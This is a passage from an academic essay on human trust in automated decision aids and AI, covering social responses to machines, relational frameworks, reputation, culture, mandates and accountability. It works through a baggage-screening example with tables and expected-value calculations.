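One answer to Ryan is that people respond to machines socially, whatever the machines are like inside. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh calls the result "quasi trust", because the machine appears to its user as something like another person. Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves popularized research on such responses in the 1990s.

Al-Natour and colleagues tested whether a decision aid could seem to care. They recruited 195 women to use an online skincare adviser, which appeared as an avatar and asked 30 multiple-choice questions, some about sensitive matters such as birth control. Each woman used one of eight versions, which covered every combination of three features. The adviser could explain why it needed each piece of information, explain how each answer would affect the recommendation, and express sympathy, for instance by saying sorry when a user reported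 a skin condition.

Explanations and expressions of feeling made the adviser seem more informative and caring. These impressions were associated with a stronger belief in its competence and integrity, a friendlier atmosphere and greater satisfaction. Participants rated the adviser before they saw any recommendation, so the quality of its advice can't have affected their ratings, and the ratings can't show whether anyone would have followed the advice.

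The women may have been reacting to more than apparent kindness. An expression of sympathy that fits a particular answer also shows that the program has registered the answer, which is weak evidence of competence. The link between seeming to care and seeming competent is also less certain than the effect of the design features, because the researchers assigned the features at random but could only ask people about their impressions, all after the same session.

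If the effect is entirely social, Ryan would say that the trust is misplaced, and he has never denied that people can misplace trust. The expected-value benchmark leads to a similar conclusion, because a sympathetic remark should make someone rely on an aid more only if sympathetic aids tend to give better advice. They may not, since a designer can add the same remarks to a bad aid just as easily. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) places the moral fault with designers, who violate norms of respect and honesty if their choices encourage over-reliance or attachment that leads to deception. So the social response supports the behavioural reading of the relational account but gives no reason to think that people ought to trust aids in this way.

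People's feelings about a machine may also differ from their judgments of it. Ryan discusses a thought experiment in which the philosopher Herman Tavani imagines trying to get his wife to hospital in a self-driving car with a robot chauffeur. The robot refuses to run a red light and resists his attempts to take control. Tavani says he would feel let down but thinks it would be unfair to say the robot had betrayed him, because its programming left it no choice.

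### The people behind the aid

Ryan doesn't object to trusting the people and organisations that build and run AI systems. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* goes further and treats trust in AI as trust in relationships that the technology mediates. When the screener uses her software, she enters an indirect relationship with its developers, the airport that installed it and the lawmakers who regulate it. Ryan's objection doesn't apply to them because they can all have motives, make commitments and deserve blame.

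Tavani and Jeff Buechner would include the software itself in this network. They argue that people often trust a hospital or a city as a whole, without choosing which members to trust, and that the whole might contain artificial agents as well as human ones. Ryan replies that in their example of an eBay auction, buyers rely on the website to work but trust the company to run the sales fairly and deal with cheats. Tavani and Buechner also point out that a passenger who gets bad service can resent the airline without resenting any particular employee. Ryan objects that this suggests people place their trust in the organisation, not in each of its parts. He seems to be right about that. The network explains how trust can have several targets, but a further argument is needed to show that the software is one of them.

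Lee and See's three bases of trust give the designers a place in the user's judgement of an aid.

| Basis of trust in an aid | Counterpart in a person | What the screener might ask |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance | Ability | How often has the software missed a weapon, and what kind? |
| Process | Integrity | How does it pick out threats, and does that method suit these bags? |
| Purpose | Benevolence | What did its designers build it to do, and is the airport using it for that? |

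According to *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, early models of trust in automation focused on performance, while later work on AI has paid more attention to what users infer about a system's intentions. A baggage screener who uses threat-detection software has good reason to ask how it works and what it was designed for, as well as how well it performs. Suppose the software found 90% of the threats in a test. If she also knows that it looks for dense metal shapes, she can expect it to miss a ceramic knife, even if the test included none. If she knows that the vendor designed it for cabin bags, she can be cautious when the airport starts using it on freight.

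Purpose can partly stand in for benevolence because it connects the aid to somebody's intentions. But a friend's goodwill is directed at me and continues while I depend on her, whereas the designers had users in general in mind and may have moved on to another product. Jones's version of trust is hard to apply because an engineer who has never heard of this screener can't be moved by the thought that she in particular is counting on him, though he could be moved by the thought that screeners as a group are. Baier's version fits more easily, since she accepts that people can trust someone who doesn't know he is trusted.

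The screener's trust in the vendor may be a good reason to use the software at all, though well-meaning engineers can make a bad scanner. That trust stays the same from one bag to the next, so it won't help her decide which flags to believe. For that, she needs to know about the software's performance and process.

Hatherley thinks patients can trust a doctor who uses an AI system and interprets its output, as long as the system is just another tool, like a stethoscope. But he argues that if the system becomes better than doctors at diagnosis, doctors will have an obligation to defer to it, and patients will depend on something they can't trust.

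This conclusion seems too strong. A doctor who defers to a better diagnostic system still has to choose a sound one, notice when a patient falls outside the group it works for, and care what happens if it is wrong. Patients can trust her to do all of that. Hatherley deliberately leaves out trust in institutions, so he doesn't consider whether patients could also trust the hospital that tested the system.

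### Interdependence without goodwill

A relation might require only that two parties affect each other's results; it doesn't have to involve goodwill. Verhagen et al., in *The Influence of Interdependence on Trust Calibration*, arrange the relationships between people and machines in a hierarchy from complete independence to required interdependence, in which neither could do the job alone but they can do it together. According to *Interdependence and trust analysis (ITA)*, the feasibility of a given kind of interdependence depends partly on each team member's competence and willingness, along with external factors. For a machine, willingness presumably means whether its design allows it to take on the task.

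This reply avoids the objection but leaves out much of what Baier wanted to explain. A thermostat and the air in a room affect each other, but nobody would call that trust. The reply also doesn't cover every aid, because the dependence is sometimes one-way. A conventional alarm affects its user's results, but nothing she does affects when it sounds.

It runs both ways once the aid adapts to its user. Suppose the baggage software treats every flagged bag that the screener clears without a search as a false alarm, and becomes less ready to flag bags as a result. During a busy week she clears many flagged bags at a glance. The figures for 10,000 bags, 200 of which contain threats, might change as follows:

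| | Before the busy week | After it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threats flagged | 180 | 160 |
| Harmless bags flagged | 490 | 196 |
| Chance that a flagged bag holds a threat | 27% | 45% |
| Threats among the bags it passes | 20 out of 9,330 | 40 out of 9,644 |

The software seems to the screener to have improved because more of its flags are now right, but the bags it passes are now more likely to contain a threat. If a search counts as a loss of 1 unit and a missed threat as a loss of 300, she needs odds of at least 299 to 1 that an unflagged bag is safe before she leaves it shut. Going by the software alone, those odds were 465.5 to 1 before the busy week and are about 240 to 1 after it. Because of her own behaviour, she should now search the bags that the software passes.

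### Chiou and Lee's framework

Erin Chiou and John Lee, the co-author of Lee and See's paper, developed a relational framework in 2021 for systems that interact with their users in this way. They thought that two changes had made the older approach too narrow. Automation was becoming more capable, and organisations were becoming less hierarchical. As a result, people who had supervised automation were starting to work alongside it. The framework has four concepts, which the example of the adaptive software can illustrate:

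- The decision situation is the structure of goals and dependencies in which the parties act. The screener wants a short queue and no missed weapons. The airport wants the same things but may rank them differently, and the software's settings reflect the airport's ranking.
- Semiotics concerns signs and how people interpret them. A flag looks the same after the busy week as it did before, but it now means a 45% chance of a threat instead of 27%.
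- The interaction sequence is the order in which encounters happen. If the software gives more weight to recent results, a careful week followed by a hurried one will leave it with different settings from a hurried week followed by a careful one.
- Strategy covers how the parties act over many encounters. The screener might search some flagged bags that look harmless to her so that the software doesn't learn to ignore similar ones. This wastes effort on the bag in front of her but may pay off over a month.

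The framework's smallest unit of analysis is the pair, here the screener and the software. An engineer who tested the software on a fixed set of images might find nothing wrong with it, and a supervisor who reviewed the screener's decisions might find each of them reasonable. Neither check would reveal the problem, because it comes from how the screener and the software affect each other.

Much of the earlier research aimed to calibrate trust. Chiou and John Lee instead want designers to support a process of trusting, in which the person and the automation can influence each other and resolve conflicts between their goals. In the example, the screener might correct the software by telling it that she cleared those bags because she was in a hurry. With calibration alone, she would adjust her trust to the worse settings.

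Calibration is still necessary. The screener has to know that the software's silence has become less reliable, and Lee and See's temporal specificity already requires trust to follow such changes. Their model deals less well with the fact that her choices helped produce the capability she is trying to judge. A calculating user could take that into account by considering how her decision on this bag will affect the next thousand, but the calculation would be much harder.

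Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, classifies Lee and See's model as an information-processing view of trust. This view suits a person who supervises automation and has to detect signals, as in most of the experiments on alarms and screening aids. The broader concept of trust includes this view under semiotics and adds shared decisions, values and changing situations. Chiou hypothesizes that more open environments require the broader concept, but she also writes that the narrower one has reached its limit, which is a stronger claim than a hypothesis can support. To test whether the broader concept is needed, researchers would have to check whether its additional concepts predict users' behavior better than accuracy, stakes and experience do.

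### Making responsivity measurable

One criticism of the relational view is that it is too abstract to test. Chiou and her colleague Jessica Lee accept this in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*. They agree that the view needs further work before designers can use it, and they propose starting with responsivity, the ability to anticipate and provide useful responses in varied situations within a specific goal environment. Because responsivity is a quality of a machine rather than a whole way of looking at trust, an evaluator can break it into items and score them.

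Conventional measures can miss how responsive a system is to its user. A fast response normally counts as good performance, but it may interrupt the user at a bad moment. A vendor can list a system's limitations in its terms of use, but a responsive system would warn the user when she is about to run into one.

The project team, funded by the US Department of Defense, listed problems that arise when people work with machines and might affect trust. They settled on 15 items and sorted them into five criteria. The examples below apply these to the screener.

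| Criterion | What the machine should do | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ability | Have the information, time and equipment for its task, and give timely notice when it lacks them | Warn her that a faulty detector has blurred the image |
| Human-centred | Anticipate the person's needs and notice when she misses a signal | Repeat a flag that she seems to have overlooked |
| Collaboration | Make the division of work clear and take the initiative when appropriate | Offer to sort the simplest bags when the queue grows |
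| Contextualisation | Monitor and interpret changes in its surroundings and in itself | Register that many December bags contain wrapped presents |
| Prioritisation | Put shared goals ahead of the person's own goals when they conflict | Keep flagging suspicious bags although she wants to clear the queue |

The researchers then looked for evidence on these criteria. Sixteen database searches and references from key articles produced 2,981 titles. They classed 315 of these as highly relevant and prioritized them for full review. They found substantial support for every criterion and no study that identified a gap in the list. Some criteria, such as the importance of feedback, were much easier to support than others.

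That is a sensible start but not strong evidence. Their example search combined "adaptability" with trust and various words for machines, which will tend to find researchers who think adaptability matters for trust. Nobody is likely to have published a study of what was missing from a list that didn't exist yet, either. The team planned to turn the criteria into a scoring guide and test it with human participants, to see whether it measures what it should and whether the scores predict relevant outcomes.

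A correlation between responsivity scores and existing trust questionnaires would be encouraging but might not mean much. Chiou describes another scorecard for AI systems, with nine criteria taken from standards for human intelligence analysis. Its justification came mainly from computer and information science, yet it correlated surprisingly well with accepted measures of trust. A better test would be whether responsivity predicts how well a person and a machine cope when the task changes. Researchers would also have to separate responsivity from usefulness, perhaps by comparing two aids that are equally accurate and take equal effort to use, only one of which adjusts to its user. If people relied on both equally, responsivity would add nothing to a calculative account.

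Chiou and Jessica Lee give the example of a commander whose goals should take priority over those of the person working with the machine. An aid could therefore score well on responsivity by working against its immediate user. On Lee and See's definition, that user would then have less reason to trust the aid, because it would be less likely to help her achieve her goals. She might still accept it if she identified with the organisation and thought its goals were fair. This would be the kind of trust Kramer and Tyler had in mind, which a score for one person and one machine would not measure.

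## Reputation, colleagues and institutions

A new screener usually hears about the software before she uses it. The trainer praises it, an older colleague calls it useless, and somebody mentions that the regulator approved it. These comments may change how much she trusts the software, but that change supports the relational account only if the comments do more than inform her.

### Hearsay

In 1995, Bliss, Dunn and Fuller studied hearsay about an alarm. According to Lee and See, false alarms tend to slow people's responses to warnings, but gossip that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted this effect. That the gossip was false doesn't count against the calculative account, because a person who calculates from a false report will get a false answer.

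If hearsay works as information, its effect should fade with experience, and Guo and Yang's counting model can show how quickly. Suppose an alarm is right three times in ten. One screener has heard nothing about it and starts with the equivalent of one success and one failure. Another has heard, and believes, that it was right eight of the last ten times, so she starts with nine successes and three failures.

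| Alarms she has checked herself | Trust if she heard nothing | Trust if she heard praise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

After a user has experienced a hundred alarms, other people's praise for the aid should hardly affect her trust. If it still raised her trust by 20 points, a lack of experience could not explain the effect. An experimenter would have to test this by following people for much longer than it takes to introduce a rumour about the aid.

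A calculating user would also consider where a report came from. Lee and See mention that second-hand trust is influenced by the strength of people's social links and by their ability to connect other people's situations with their own. This ability matters to a calculation because a colleague who screens freight may know little about cabin bags. The strength of the link is harder to classify. A screener may believe a close friend because the friend has no reason to mislead her, or because disagreeing with a friend is unpleasant.

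Descriptions of a machine's purpose can have a similar effect. Muir and Moray found that operators who read what an automatic system was for started with a high level of faith in it, before they had seen much of its performance. People also seemed to think that a television set used only for news provided better content than a general-purpose set. The operators had learned something relevant about their system, but it's less clear what the television viewers had learned, because limiting a set to news doesn't improve the content it shows.

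Official encouragement sometimes fails. *A Review of Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lockey, Gillespie and colleagues, 2021), which covers 102 articles, describes a street game in which teams received entirely accurate automated advice. The organisers told them that following it was vital to their progress, yet the teams regularly mistrusted the advice and often ignored it. This may be because the message conveyed the stakes but not how often the advice was right.

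### Pilots and plant operators

Members of an occupation often share an attitude to automation. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) describes how Victor Riley compared students with pilots in a simple computer task. Participants had to classify characters as letters or numbers while correcting the random movements of a marker. They could hand the classification to an automated system that was right either 50% or 90% of the time. Only 35% of the students did so under normal conditions and 50% when the workload was high, and the proportion didn't fall after the automation failed. In a later experiment, a third of the pilots kept using the automation throughout a period of failure.

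Lee and See report that Riley's pilots trusted and relied on automation more than his students did. They attribute this to culture, in the sense of the long experience that a group of workers shares. A pilot's years of flying with good autopilots are also evidence that automation works, so she should start with a higher estimate of p.

It is harder to explain in this way the behaviour of the pilots who carried on during the failure. An autopilot's record is little evidence of how well a program sorts characters, and the program's own mistakes should soon have outweighed it. Professional habit is one possible explanation, but the students also failed to react to a failure, so this insensitivity isn't peculiar to pilots. Pilots also differ from students in age, training and how they were selected for their jobs, and the comparison can't separate the effects of these differences from those of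 cockpit culture.

Shoshana Zuboff observed that in factories introducing computerised controls, operators who already had experience with computer systems trusted and accepted the new automation more. Their trust began with trial and error, then came to depend on understanding how the technology worked, and ended as a kind of faith. One operator told her that he used to judge a boiler by its sounds, its smells and the colour of the fire. "I feel uncomfortable being away from these sights and smells," he said.

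This discomfort was more than nostalgia, because he had lost information as well as a familiar way of working. The new instruments may have been more accurate than his ears, but without the fire in front of him he had no independent way to check them. A calculating operator would also have been cautious until he found a way to do so.

Hearsay may be the best evidence available about the US Air Force's automatic ground collision avoidance system. Unlike a typical decision aid, the system takes control. When it predicts that an F-16 is about to hit the ground, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and returns control to the pilot. In *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler, Hoffmann and colleagues (2017) interviewed F-16 pilots about how their opinions of the system had developed, including the stories they had heard about it. The pilots generally trusted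 it but remained somewhat sceptical, and its record of saving lives contributed to their trust.

Most pilots will never need the system to save them, so a pilot who relied only on her own experience would learn mostly about its nuisances and almost nothing about how it performs in an emergency. Accounts of other pilots' rescues give her the evidence she needs to calculate how far to trust it. These accounts aren't a random sample, since dramatic rescues make better stories than uneventful flights, but so do dramatic malfunctions. The study supports the view that reputation matters in the field, but doesn't show that it mattered beyond its value as evidence.

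### National culture

Much of the older research on national culture concerns trust between people or in websites. Lee and See describe a survey of 1,136 Japanese and 501 American respondents in which the Americans were more trusting of people in general and cared more about reputation, while the Japanese placed more value on dealing with people they had personal ties to. One explanation is that stable commitments in Japan make dealings less uncertain, so people need trust less. If so, a low score on a trust questionnaire may mean that people in a society seldom need trust, rather than that they are unusually suspicious.

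Trust can differ even between neighbouring countries. In a comparison of online shoppers, customers from Finland, Sweden and Iceland all trusted a website with a simple design, but the Finns were the most wary of a complex one and the Icelanders the least wary. Another study found that differences in general social trust accounted for over 64% of the variation between countries in internet adoption. Wealth may explain part of this link, because countries with high social trust also tend to be rich, and rich countries could afford the internet first.

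In *The Effect of Culture on Trust in Automation*, Chien, Lewis and colleagues (2018) gave people in the United States, Taiwan and Turkey the same computer tasks. In a target-detection task, they varied the automation's reliability and the workload. These changes had broadly similar effects in all three countries, but people's initial trust and the size of some effects differed between countries.

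The calculative account would predict similar reactions to reliability. It is also compatible with differences in initial trust, because people who grew up with unreliable machines, or with companies that exaggerate, should expect less from a new system. Those differences would support the relational account only if they remained among people with the same experience of technology. Researchers can't assign people to a nationality at random, so they would have to measure that experience and compare people who have had similar experience. They would also have to check that people in Taipei and Pittsburgh mean the same thing by a rating of 4.

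### When a person and an aid disagree

In 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane were on course to collide. *In Automation We Trust?*, by Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn, recounts that the automated systems on board told one pilot to descend and the other to climb. The first pilot obeyed, but the second followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend, and the planes collided.

Suppose an aid is right 90% of the time, a human adviser is right 80% of the time, and they make their mistakes independently. The odds are 9 to 1 that the aid is right and 4 to 1 that the adviser is. If they contradict each other and exactly one of them is right, the odds favour the aid by 9 to 4, a probability of about 69%.

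The stakes don't affect this calculation if wrongly believing either source does the same damage. A larger loss then makes both mistakes worse by the same amount, so the better choice stays the same. If people turned to human advisers specifically when the danger was greater, the calculative account would have difficulty explaining it.

Pearson and colleagues asked 126 students to choose the safest of three routes for a military convoy through a hostile city. The automated aid was a map showing where bombs had exploded and where insurgents were active. Its recommendation was implicit, since one route had the fewest bomb sites and the least enemy territory beside it. In a 30-second video, an intelligence officer with separate information recommended a different route. The students then chose a route and filled in questionnaires about their trust in each source, the risk and their workload.

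Students who thought the situation was riskier trusted the officer more. Each additional standard deviation of perceived risk went with about a quarter of a standard deviation more trust in the officer, after adjustment for workload and general willingness to trust. Perceived risk made no clear difference to trust in the map, but students who reported a higher workload trusted the map less.

This resembles the pattern that would count against the calculative account, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The researchers didn't vary the danger. They asked about it in a single question after the choice, so the students who believed the officer may have come to see the city as more dangerous because of what he said. The paper also reports how much people trusted each source but not which route they took, and people may trust the officer more without following his advice.

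An earlier experiment by Lyons and Stokes did vary the risk, and participants relied more on the automation when the risk was higher. But it had only 40 participants, and Pearson and colleagues doubt that the human adviser's recommendations were consistent. The two studies do not settle how risk affects reliance on the automation.

Pearson and colleagues, citing Kirlik, suggest a more ordinary explanation for the link between workload and distrust. Judging the map may have seemed more work than it was worth, because the students had to work out its recommendation for themselves, whereas the officer said which route he preferred. The workload questionnaire was also not very consistent (reliability 0.49, where 1 would be perfect), partly because people who were clicking a mouse had to rate how physically demanding the task was.

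Lee and See describe an experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan in which people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump. Some handed it to an automatic controller. Others thought they were handing it to another operator, but the same automatic controller did the work, so the supposed human and the machine did not differ in quality. People who thought that others saw them as less trustworthy were more likely to hand the pump to the supposed operator. Their view of their own reputation had no such effect on whether they used the automation.

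This is better evidence for a relational effect than anything in the convoy study. A person's reputation is not evidence of whether someone else can run a pump, so the effect is hard to interpret as a response to accuracy. The researchers suggest that people see responsibility as shared when they work with another person, but as theirs alone when they work with a machine. If so, the relational account may describe the use of human help better than the use of automated aids. Trust was also more closely related to delegation when people thought they were dealing with automation.

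Dzindolet and colleagues similarly found that people said they preferred automated aids to human ones, but were more likely to reject help from an automated aid when they should have accepted it. A questionnaire about trust would therefore have wrongly predicted their behaviour.

### Regulators and organisations

People often rely on institutions to judge what they can't judge themselves. A passenger has no figures on the baggage software, but she may assume that the airport wouldn't use it unless somebody had tested it. She can then use the airport's approval to estimate p in Coleman's condition.

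Trust that depends on an institution can disappear when the institution is gone. Lee and See cite an experiment by Malhotra and Murnighan in which trust between people declined substantially once binding contracts were removed. A calculating partner should also become more cautious at that point, because good behaviour under a binding contract is weak evidence about how someone will behave without one. The decline is therefore not necessarily a failure to appreciate a partner who has behaved well.

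The largest recent survey on the subject is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. It covered over 48,000 people in 47 countries, according to the university's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. More than half were unwilling to trust AI. Yet 66% reported using it intentionally and regularly, according to Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (2025). At least 16% of respondents therefore used AI regularly but were unwilling to trust it.

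Gillespie and Lockey's research distinguishes four pathways to trust, which correspond quite closely to the parts of a calculation:

| Pathway | What it covers | Place in Coleman's condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Institutional | Confidence in laws, safeguards and the organisations that build and use AI | Mostly p, though safeguards can also reduce L |
| Benefit | What people expect to gain from AI | G |
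| Risk | What people fear could go wrong | L, and the chance of losing it |
| Knowledge | How well people understand AI and feel able to use it | How well they can estimate all three |

Only the institutional pathway is very relevant to the relational account, and even there the support is ambiguous, because the same questionnaire answer would fit two different reasons for trust. Someone may trust an aid because she thinks regulators test such aids, which is an inference about accuracy. Or she may trust it because she identifies with her country's institutions and regards their approval as a reason in itself.

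Earlier evidence suggests that the institutional pathway is important. Lockey and colleagues cite a national survey in which beliefs about the adequacy of regulation and governance were the strongest driver of trust in AI. But "driver" implies causation, which answers to one questionnaire can't establish. If general optimism about technology correlated at 0.7 with both trust in AI and confidence in regulation, those two would correlate at 0.49 even if neither affected the other. Trust in AI could also influence beliefs about regulation, since a person who likes using AI may conclude that the rules must be adequate.

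Statistical models can adjust only for things the survey asked about and measured well. A pathway can look stronger than the others because its questions were clearer or because they resembled the questions about trust. Comparing the sizes of the four pathways therefore shows which answers best predict trust, but not how much trust would rise if a government passed a law.

National differences in the survey raise the same problem. Three in five people in emerging economies trust AI, compared with two in five in advanced ones. Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025) quotes Gillespie's explanation that this is probably due to the greater relative benefits of AI in emerging economies. That is a calculative explanation for a difference that might otherwise be attributed to culture. It's plausible, but a survey at one point in time can't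 rule out alternatives, such as people in emerging economies having heard fewer stories about AI going wrong.

All of this concerns AI in general, which may have little to do with whether somebody believes a particular alarm. Lockey and colleagues describe a series of experiments on medical care that come closer to that case. People were reluctant to use care from an AI provider unless the AI supported a human provider's decision. They may have expected the combination to be more accurate, since a doctor can catch some of the AI's errors. They may also have wanted a person who was answerable to them. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could show everyone the same measured accuracy and vary only who stands behind the aid. But an endorsement might reassure people about situations that the accuracy test didn't cover, so the experimenter would also have to ask what they expected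 the aid to do in those situations.

### Being seen to use AI

Colleagues also form opinions of the person who uses an aid. *Evidence of a Social Evaluation Penalty for Using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 participants. People who imagined using an AI tool at work expected others to think them lazier and less competent than if they had used a non-AI tool. They were largely right, as participants who read about employees judged those who got help from AI more harshly than those who got other help or none.

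The penalty for using AI varied. In a hiring task, people who seldom used AI were less likely to choose a candidate who used it, while frequent users tended to prefer one who did. The penalty was also smaller when AI was clearly useful for the job. Observers may have taken AI use as a sign of low ability, assuming that people ask for help because they need it. Because that is a judgment about the user rather than the aid, the penalty would remain even if the aid were perfectly accurate.

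Professionals also judge each other by how they use AI. Haiyang Yang, Tinglong Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Peer Perceptions of Clinicians Using Generative AI in Medical Decision-Making*, gave each of 276 clinicians one of three descriptions of a doctor. The clinicians rated the doctor's clinical skill highest when she used no AI, lower when she used it only to verify her own judgement, and lowest when it was her main tool for making decisions.

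Colleagues' disapproval could discourage someone from using the aid even if she has no doubts about it. In the baggage example, the software saved about 0.73 units per bag. If a screener's colleagues despised people who relied on it, and their contempt outweighed that saving, she would do better to search every bag by hand. Her estimate of p would not have changed, so showing her the test results would not help, though showing them to her colleagues might.

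Both experiments used descriptions of strangers, but opinions of a real colleague depend on years of other evidence. A doctor whose peers know she is good may lose little standing by consulting an AI, while a trainee could lose more. The size of the penalty at work is therefore uncertain. Its effect on reliance is also uncertain, because workers can respond to disapproval by hiding their use of AI.

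The penalty probably can't explain why people in laboratories give accurate aids too little weight, because they usually work without colleagues watching. It could add to the same error in a hospital, though. A doctor who forms her own opinion first and uses the AI only to confirm it will look better to her peers than one who defers to it. If the AI diagnoses more accurately than she does, her patients will do worse whenever she overrules it to protect her standing.

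## Mandates, accountability and liability

A doctor can come to rely on an AI more or less without changing her opinion of it. She may rely on it less if her colleagues look down on her for using it, and more if her hospital orders her to use it or if a jury could blame her for disagreeing with it when she turns out to be wrong.

### What an organisation can require

A mandate can require an organisation to have an aid, or require a person to consult it, follow it, or justify overriding it. These requirements would have different effects at the point where a person checks the aid's output, but people use "mandate" for all of them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), for example, applies the word to anything from a stated expectation that employees will use AI to enforced adoption.

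| What the mandate requires | What it means for the screener | Effect on reliance | Possible effect on trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Having the aid | The airport must install the software | None by itself, since she can ignore it | She may infer that somebody tested it |
| Consulting it | She must read its message before she decides | None unless a message changes her mind | She sees more of its successes and failures |
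| Following it | She must search the flagged bags and no others | Complete, if she obeys | The rule limits what she can learn about it |
| Justifying overrides | She must explain herself whenever she departs from its advice | Grows with the trouble of explaining | Unclear, since looking for reasons could raise or lower her opinion |

If a mandate required the screener to follow the software, she would open only flagged bags and find a threat in about 27% of them. She would never see that more than 99% of the bags it passes contain no threat. If she based her trust on a count of the successes and failures she saw, it would settle near 0.27, although the software classifies about 95% of all bags correctly. She could therefore come to distrust the software while relying on it completely.

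### The price of an override

Suppose a missed threat counts as a loss of 1,000 units and a search as a loss of 1. With the original software, 20 of the 9,330 bags it passes contain a threat, so leaving a passed bag shut has an expected loss of 2.14 units. A screener with only the software's result to go on should therefore search the bag.

Now suppose the airport penalises her by P units each time she searches a bag that the software passed. A search now costs her 1 + P, and she does better to leave the bag shut if

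1 + P > 2.14

Any penalty above 1.14 therefore makes her rely on the software when it flags nothing. Her estimate of its accuracy hasn't changed, and neither has the airport's interest in finding weapons. For every 10,000 bags, the airport saves 9,330 units in searches and loses 20,000 in missed threats, so its own rule leaves it 10,670 units worse off.

The penalty could be a long form or a wait for the supervisor instead of a fine. If the airport thought it fairer to penalise only the searches that find nothing, the critical penalty would rise only from 1.14 to 1.15, because 9,310 of the 9,330 bags are harmless.

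The airport could get the same result without punishing any searches. Suppose it excuses her from a share s of the blame for a missed threat whenever she followed the software. Her expected loss from leaving a passed bag shut becomes

2.14 × (1 − s)

This is less than the cost of a search once s exceeds about 53%, so she should not search the bag if she expects to carry less than 47% of the blame.

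The calculative account easily explains all of this. The penalty and the excuse change the screener's gains and losses in Coleman's condition, but they don't change p, the chance that the software is right. The number of bags she leaves shut is again a poor measure of her trust.

Most people also obey some rules that nobody enforces. A screener might follow the software because she thinks her supervisor has the right to decide how the checkpoint works. An experimenter could test for this motive by keeping the rule but removing any chance that someone would catch her breaking it. If she still complied, fear of a penalty couldn't be the reason.

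### Technology that people can't refuse

Most research on why employees accept new technology has involved people who were free to refuse it. In these studies, people intended to use a system mainly if they thought it was useful and easy to use. *Do I really have to?* (Brown, Massey and colleagues, 2002) tested these ideas in a bank where employees had to use the technology, and found that the relationships among these factors differed from those in the usual models.

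Employees' opinions of a system almost inevitably explain less about who uses it when use is mandatory than when it is voluntary. If all 100 employees in a branch use a system because they must, their opinions can't explain who uses it. They may still explain who complains, who uses it carelessly or who leaves.

In *A Theoretical Extension of the Technology Acceptance Model*, Venkatesh and Davis (2000) compared two organisations where using a new system was voluntary with two where it was mandatory. They questioned 156 people before the system arrived, then one month and three months after. Their model added social influence to the usual explanations of how useful people find a system and whether they intend to use it. The results strongly supported the model at all four organisations.

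Social influence can lead an employee to use a system with or without changing her opinion of it. Colleagues may convince her, perhaps for good reasons, that the system is useful, or she may use it just because her manager expects her to. Only the second case is use without trust. Asking whether she intends to use the system won't distinguish the two cases, because an employee who can't refuse it will presumably say yes.

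*Organisational influences on attitudes in mandatory system use environments*, a study of a compulsory system at a company that owned several banks, points to subjective norms, meaning what people believe others expect of them, as one influence on attitudes. Attitudes to a compulsory system can worsen over time, even if managers hope that people will come to like it. *User adoption of mandatory enterprise technology* surveyed stockbrokers on the floor of the Nigerian Stock Exchange twice over four years and found that they came to view their compulsory technology more negatively. Two surveys can't establish whether compulsion was the cause, since the system may have aged badly or the brokers may have seen better ones elsewhere.

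Some operators have found creative ways to disable automation that they distrust but that a company or regulator requires them to use. Similarly, a screener could record a search that she never made. The airport's records would then show perfect compliance with the software, even though she didn't rely on it at all.

People in the banks and at the stock exchange worked with these systems all day, and using such a system is different from believing a particular alert. The studies are good evidence that people's use of a system doesn't always match their opinion of it, but they can't establish how a mandate affects someone's response when an aid gives her advice she thinks is wrong.

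### Having to explain a decision

Accountability is the expectation of having to justify one's decision to others. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, distinguishes it from responsibility, which is an obligation set in advance. For example, a baggage screener who is responsible for finding weapons is also accountable if she expects somebody to ask why she left a particular bag shut.

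*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes how people may behave when they have no particular reason to expect such questions. Eighty students performed a simulated flight task, tracking a moving target with a joystick while watching a map and four gauges. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told them that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and other instruments were always accurate.

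The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions, the aid gave a recommendation that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average. Only one student never made this error, and 23% made it all six times. Even so, the aid raised the average number of correct responses from about 84 to 89 out of 100.

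On average, the students trusted the aid less than it deserved. They thought its recommendations were right about 82% of the time, when the actual figure was 94%. They still relied on it in cases where a glance at a gauge would have exposed the mistake, so overrating the aid doesn't explain why they followed it.

Perhaps the students didn't think the glance was worth the effort. If a recommendation has an 18% chance of being wrong, checking it is worthwhile only when the effort is less than 18% of the loss from a mistake. The students were there to fulfil a course requirement and probably had little to lose from a mistake. Making people accountable should help by giving them more to lose.

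Accountability seems to help students make fewer errors with automated aids. Wilkins reports that when Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested accountability in 2000, it reduced both missed events and mistaken actions. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a simulated combat task in which 52 students had to identify targets with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those held accountable.

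Professional pilots were harder to influence. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly simulated flights in which they could make the same two kinds of error. The experimenters' demands for accountability had no significant effect. Errors varied instead with whether the pilots reported an internalised sense of accountability for their performance.

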